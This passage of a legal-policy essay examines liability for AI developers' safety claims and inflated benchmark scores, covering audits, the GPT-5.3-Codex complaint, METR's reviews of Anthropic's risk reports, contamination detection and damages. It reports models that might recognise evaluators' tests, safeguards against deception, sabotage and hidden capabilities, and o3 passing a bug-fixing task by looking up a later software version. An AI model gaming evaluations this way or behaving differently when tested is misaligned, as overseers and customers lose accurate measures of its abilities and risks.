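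According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can more easily confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised than that those tests show how the model behaves outside testing. The auditors may also become defendants if they have the kind of public duty that widens liability under section 552 of the Restatement. That would depend on whom Illinois meant the audits to protect.

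The European penalties are much larger. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be €1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion. The Commission can fine a developer for negligence, even if it acted in good faith. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a developer that refuses access. But the penalty for misleading information covers what a developer tells the Commission, while the EU's ordinary advertising rules cover a launch post aimed at customers. A separate provision lets national authorities fine companies up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving them misleading information about other AI systems.

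### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

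OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that the company's internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

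OpenAI's answer works better against one of the two violations at issue than the other. If the complaint is that OpenAI made a misleading statement about compliance, an honest and reasonable reading of an ambiguous document is a defence. But SB 53 separately penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and the good-faith exception applies only to statements. The outcome on that charge would depend on what the framework required, and a court might be reluctant to let OpenAI settle the meaning of its own framework afterwards, in the same document that announced the model.

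For its second point, OpenAI relies on substitute tests, a kind of benchmark, and admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objects that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The same result can help a developer's sales and undermine its safety claims. A company that tells customers its agent can work all day unsupervised is creating evidence against any statement to regulators that the agent lacks autonomy. It also has a reason to prefer tests of dangerous abilities on which its models do badly, which would be gaming benchmarks for low scores instead of the usual high ones.

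No penalty, lawsuit or official finding appears to have followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

### What a qualified safety claim looks like under review

Anthropic's August risk report is much more careful than an advertisement that calls a model safe. It divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims with different degrees of confidence. For example, it calls severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", but says that if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

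Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tested this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

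In a lawsuit, each side could quote this review. "The risk is low" is an opinion, and an outside expert's agreement is good evidence that it was reasonable. A claimant would do better to attack the developer's reasons for that opinion. A developer that told readers the risk was low because its monitoring worked well, despite unpublished examples to the contrary, could mislead them even if the risk really was low. The reason also determines how long the conclusion holds. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that provides little reassurance about its successor, which a customer who signs a two-year contract will probably receive.

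Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

### Whether liability makes developers publish less

Developers can reasonably object that the more they publish about safety, the more they can be sued for. Anthropic allowed METR to publish a review that a claimant's lawyer could quote against it. A competitor that published two vague pages and invited no reviewers would have given claimants far less to use, and under *Macquarie* a company that says nothing at all is usually safe from investor claims.

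Some evidence from securities law supports the objection. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from suits over forecasts that turned out to be wrong. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that a sample of 523 technology and pharmaceutical companies issued more forecasts afterwards. Fear of lawsuits seems to have kept some companies quiet, although forecasts are not safety tests, and issuing more of them is not necessarily better for investors.

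Developers may also promise less. Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first company to supplement its own safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains no binding provisions on models used internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the criticism and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the framework is necessary for flexibility. If SB 53 enforces the weaker document and not the safety policy, the company can break the policy's stronger promises without the penalty for violating its framework, though it would still have to avoid misleading statements about those promises.

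SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish frameworks and test results, so they can no longer stay silent, but they still have some control over how much they say. They write their own frameworks and choose most of their own tests. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 lets them redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and their assessments of internal models go to the state confidentially. Developers can also challenge compulsory disclosure in court, as xAI has done with another California statute, which requires summaries of training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that statute while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. xAI is appealing.

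A second reply is that SB 53 has a good-faith exception, so a developer that reports a score honestly, describes the test's known weaknesses and turns out to be wrong should have little to fear from that statute. But the exception doesn't apply to other laws. The FTC can act against an honest but unsupported claim, and a buyer can enforce an honest but false warranty. No court has yet explained what precautions make a safety claim reasonable. Until one does, a cautious lawyer will probably advise a developer to leave out the most informative details.

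Independent testing could reduce the need to trust either the developer or its lawyers, but evaluators usually depend on the developer for access. In November 2026 METR published a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material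 and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

The Illinois audits and the European Commission's powers would at least prevent developers from refusing access to outsiders, but a model could still recognise an auditor's tests as easily as it recognises the developer's.

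## Proving that a benchmark was gamed and measuring the loss

Customers and competitors have no power to audit a developer, so before they sue, they can only test the model on sale and argue from its answers that the published score is too high. Such tests are fairly good at detecting an inflated score but much worse at showing what caused it. Even a claimant who proves both the inflation and its cause may struggle to show how much the inflation cost them.

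### New questions that are equally hard

One method is to write new questions in the style of the benchmark and see whether the score falls. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%, but the leading models of the time hardly dropped.

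Zhang and colleagues tested whether the new questions were harder, as a developer will object. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Human solvers finished an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. A claimant's expert should include such a model, because it cannot have memorised the old questions.

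Newer tests alter familiar tasks instead. One of them, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a rerun in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops don't prove that either developer trained on the test, because the developers may have trained on similar tasks, or the alterations may have made the tasks harder.

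A claimant can also use questions published after the developer finished training, such as those from a later mathematics competition. These may be harder or easier than the old questions, and they are not always new. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) notes that similar versions of several problems from a 2025 American competition were online before it took place. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that compares results across benchmarks to detect whether scores on a benchmark became inflated after its release.

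### A fall from 85% to 70%

Suppose a model scores 85% on 500 public questions and 70% on 500 new ones written by the claimant's expert. The standard error of the 15-point gap is √(0.85 × 0.15/500 + 0.70 × 0.30/500), or 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 9.9 to 20.1 points, and chance alone would almost never produce such a gap.

The developer would offer other explanations:

- The new questions are harder.
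- Some of the new questions have wrong reference answers or a faulty scorer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports such flaws in all six physics benchmarks that experts audited, and concludes that they substantially understated what models could do.
- The expert used different settings. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, recount that Google used a non-standard prompting technique to claim that its Gemini model beat GPT-4 on one benchmark. Under standard conditions GPT-4 did better.
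- The developer has updated the model since it published the score.
- The developer trained the model on the benchmark's style and format but not on its questions.

The expert can check whether the new questions are harder by testing a second model that probably never saw the public ones. If that model scores 80% on the public questions and 74% on the new ones, the new questions seem to be 6 points harder, which leaves 9 points unexplained. But the second model's results add uncertainty. If all the errors are independent, the interval around those 9 points runs from 1.7 to 16.3. The claimant's gap, which was at least 10 points before this adjustment, could now be below 2. More questions and more comparison models would narrow the interval.

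If the model answers every memorised question correctly and 70% of the rest, it must have memorised half the benchmark, or 250 questions, for contamination to explain the full 15-point gap between 70% and 85%. An expert who searches for memorised questions and finds only three would struggle to show that contamination explains the whole gap.

### Models that recite the test

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model that can recite the benchmark. In the usual test, the expert gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it completes the question word for word. Anand measured how often this test gives a false positive, using seven models and 60 competition problems that had probably not been in their training data. When given 40% or 60% of a problem, the models never completed it exactly. When given 80%, they completed it exactly 8.6% of the time, often because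 little remained except a stock ending such as "Find m+n". On the 30 problems from 2026, which none of the models can have seen in training, the rate was still 6.2%.

A model that rarely completes benchmark problems from memory may still be contaminated. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete 54.6% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark after seeing 60% of each. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek developed from it, which completed only 2.6%. The newer model may still benefit from having seen the questions, even though it has lost most of the ability to recite them.

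*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that after Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one programming problem, it wrote out the next four problems in the benchmark, along with their official solutions and a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of that benchmark and 80% of GSM8K, while a comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9% and less than 1%. Coincidence cannot plausibly explain the recitation, because the recited problems were not in the prompt.

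Proving that a model memorised questions does not establish how much this raised its score. The same paper recalculates each score by marking every recited question wrong, which cuts ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6. A defence expert would argue that this method overstates the inflation. On GSM8K, it cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but ERNIE could score at most 19.9% because it had recited all the other questions. ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the questions it had not recited, which suggests that its score was inflated by about 5 points, not 74, although it may also have trained on questions that it did not recite.

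A model's output can also show knowledge of a hidden scorer. In one task, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, and it listed the four vocal ranges that only the hidden tests specified. Its developer, Moonshot, could reply that music textbooks give standard ranges. Moonshot would have more trouble explaining another finding in the paper, that the model kept applying hidden rules after researchers had edited a task to contradict them.

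Other methods look for statistical traces, such as unusual confidence in a benchmark's exact wording. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of these methods in 335 trials, and they gave the right answer in 201 (60%). The best method needed a comparison set of similar questions that the model had definitely not seen. Without one, it could mistake an ordinary difference between two sets of questions for evidence that the model had trained on the benchmark.

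Developers will commission audits too, and a finding of "no evidence" may mean only that the audit was weak. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives an approximate formula for the smallest contaminated share that an audit will detect 80% of the time, if it wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The share is 2.486/(e√m), where m is the number of questions and e is the gap between the detector's average results for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. With 500 questions and e = 0.5, the share is 22%. That audit would probably miss the contamination if 50 questions had leaked but should detect it if 250 had. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for planning small audits.

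### Comparing the tested version with the one on sale

A claimant in case 4 has to show that two versions differ. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) does this by asking obscure factual questions to which a model reliably gives the same answer, even a wrong one. In tests on 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few of these comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

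Fang and colleagues designed the method to catch dishonest resellers, and it requires access to both versions. A developer in case 4 may have withdrawn the leaderboard version, and the claimant would then have to rely on answers saved by the leaderboard's operator. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that legitimate differences in how a provider runs a model can also produce a mismatch that looks like substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a provider can blame a lower score on temperature, the setting that controls randomness, if it hasn't disclosed the temperature it uses.

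### What the developer's records can prove

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace records of what a developer trained on. In American lawsuits, claimants can get such records through *discovery*, in which each side must hand over relevant material in proportion to what is at stake. In a benchmark case, a claimant would want:

- the filters meant to remove benchmark questions from the training data, and records of what they caught, which could separate case 1 from case 2;
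- the scores of every version the developer tested, including discarded ones, for case 3;
- records of which version earned the published score, for case 4;
- results on the developer's own private tests, which may be the best measure of the model's real ability;
- complete logs of the benchmark runs.

Logs matter because a final score may not show how a model achieved it. When CAISI searched its own logs, it found that OpenAI's o3 had twice solved a bug-fixing task by looking up a later version of the same software.

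The developer will object that its training data is a trade secret. Courts often respond by letting only outside lawyers and experts see the material, sometimes on a secure computer. The claimant can also ask for a search of the data for 500 particular questions instead of a full copy. If the developer deliberately destroyed electronic records to keep them out of the lawsuit, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the developer.

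### How judges screen experts

A federal judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The judge considers whether the expert's method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use and whether specialists accept it. The side calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

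An expert who shows a model 60% of each question and counts only exact completions can cite Anand's finding of no false positives, but an expert who shows 80% has to explain the 8.6% false-positive rate. *Daubert* sets no maximum error rate, but an expert who relies on statistical traces alone will have to defend their 60% success rate. The developer can also object that several of these methods are too new for specialists to have agreed on them.

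Judges can also exclude an opinion that goes too far beyond its data, as the Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An expert who finds that a model can recite 30 questions, then testifies that contamination added 15 points to its score, would risk having that testimony excluded. The rule applies equally to the defence, so an expert who testifies that an audit found nothing should be able to say how much contamination it could have found.

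### Three measures of loss

*Out-of-pocket* damages are the price paid minus the value received. *Benefit-of-the-bargain* damages are the value promised minus the value received. A *price premium* is the extra amount that buyers paid because of the false claim.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a year for a model advertised at 85% that actually performs at 70%. An honestly advertised 70% model sells for $17, and a true 85% model would be worth $22. An economist estimates from a survey that the developer could have charged only $18 if it had advertised 70%. The table also gives the losses of a company that pays $50,000 a month, assuming the same proportions.

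| Measure | Subscriber | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-pocket | $3 × 12 = $36 | $7,500 × 12 = $90,000 |
| Benefit of the bargain | $5 × 12 = $60 | $12,500 × 12 = $150,000 |
| Price premium | $2 × 12 = $24 | $5,000 × 12 = $60,000 |

Buyers can normally recover the benefit of the bargain under warranty law. Most states also allow this measure for deceit, but New York limits deceit claims to out-of-pocket loss. Consumer class actions often use the price premium because an economist can estimate it for all buyers at once. In theory, the premium should be close to the out-of-pocket loss, but estimates based on a survey rarely match those based on a rival's price.

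If the leading chatbots all cost about $20 a month whatever their scores, the developer can argue that the score did not affect its price, so subscribers paid no premium. The subscriber's best answer is that developers compete on quality at a fixed price, so buyers misled by a false score get lower quality for the same money. That argument fits a benefit-of-the-bargain theory of damages much better than a price-premium theory.

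Buyers of a model with an inflated benchmark score cannot calculate their loss the way customers do in the pending suit over Claude's usage limits, because benchmark points have no unit price. In *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse (2026) recounts the customers' calculation that a $200 plan advertised as "20x more usage" than the basic paid plan gave only six times as much over a week. If the promise covered the whole month, they received 30% of what they paid for.

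An antitrust suit described in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) is at the other extreme. It alleges that the four companies coordinated a slowdown in AI development and so made subscriptions less valuable. Calculating that loss requires pricing better models that nobody released. A subscriber in case 1 who claims the benefit of the bargain may face the same difficulty if no model truly scored 85% at the time.

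A company that built a product on the model can lose far more than it paid for the model. Suppose it also spent $120,000 moving to another model and lost $200,000 in profits while its product worked badly. It can claim these *consequential* losses if they were foreseeable and it can prove them with reasonable certainty. Developers' contracts commonly exclude such losses, so the company may need to prove fraud to recover them. The developer would ask why the company did not notice the problem when it tested its own product.

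### Free models and lost sales

Someone who used a model for free has no purchase price to recover. But a start-up that chose a free downloadable model because of its score, then spent $300,000 adapting it, has lost money and could sue for it in deceit. If the developer did not know that the score was wrong, the start-up would have to rely on negligent misrepresentation. That claim often requires a special relationship with the developer, which someone who downloads a model from a public website rarely has.

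A competitor suing under the Lanham Act can claim its lost profits. Suppose an inflated score attracted 10,000 subscribers, and 30% of them would otherwise have chosen the competitor, which makes a profit of $8 a month on each subscriber. The competitor then lost $288,000 over a year. The developer will dispute the 30%, since those customers could have chosen several other models. The competitor can instead ask for the developer's profits. It then has to prove only the developer's sales, which at $20 a month come to $2.4 million for the year, and the developer has to prove any costs it wants deducted.

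### Class actions and arbitration

Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $24, but a million subscribers with the same claim have together lost $24 million. To sue for damages as a class in federal court, they must show that the legal and factual questions common to all of them outweigh those that differ from one subscriber to another.

Some subscribers may have seen the score in a launch post or a news article, and others may never have seen it. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected a nationwide class of car buyers partly because many had probably never seen the advertisements for a braking system. Lawyers can define a narrower class, such as everyone who subscribed through a page that displayed the score. Consumer statutes also help, because liability under them often depends on how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim, not on what each buyer believed.

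Tse dismissed Karl Kahn's claim under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act because Kahn had not shown that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. The other customer's claim under the Act survived. Because many people use one subscription for both work and private life, the personal-use requirement might force a class to sort its members by use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* that both customers can pursue claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, which do not depend on personal use.

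The method of calculating damages must also match the claim that succeeds, as the Supreme Court held in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013). If a judge accepts that the developer substituted a different version of the model but rejects the allegation of contamination, an economist who based damages on the whole 15-point gap must recalculate them.

Many subscribers will never reach this stage, because they agreed to settle disputes by individual arbitration. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld a consumer contract that banned class actions. OpenAI's American consumer terms have included an arbitration clause and a class waiver, and have given new users a short period to opt out. Customers can respond by filing thousands of individual claims, each of which costs the company a fee. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after receiving about 75,000 such claims. An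 arbitration clause does not bind regulators, or competitors that never accepted the terms.

### Corrections, small payments and buybacks

Customers, like competitors, can ask a court to stop an advertisement even if nobody can calculate the loss. In *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), a customer claimed that wipes sold as "flushable" were not. The Ninth Circuit let her seek an injunction because she could not trust the label in future. In California, companies cannot use arbitration clauses to take away the right to seek an injunction that protects the public.

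A court or regulator can also order a correction. In the 1970s the FTC made the maker of Listerine state in its advertising that the mouthwash would not prevent colds or sore throats. A court or regulator could similarly require an AI developer to show the correct score beside the old one on its sales page.

The settlements over Samsung's phones and Intel's processors offered buyers up to $10 and $15 respectively, while Volkswagen's repayments averaged roughly $17,000 for each car it had sold or leased. The phones and computers still worked, and buyers could not easily show how much less they would have paid for slightly slower ones. Volkswagen's cars broke pollution law in normal use, and the company had admitted installing software to cheat emissions tests. It also faced federal agencies that could demand far larger penalties than any buyer could.

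Most subscribers who relied on an inflated coding score are closer to the phone buyers. They have a useful product and can cancel within a month, so they may be able to justify a refund of only a few dollars. A hospital whose version had not passed a legally required safety test is closer to the Volkswagen owners and would have a good argument for a full refund.
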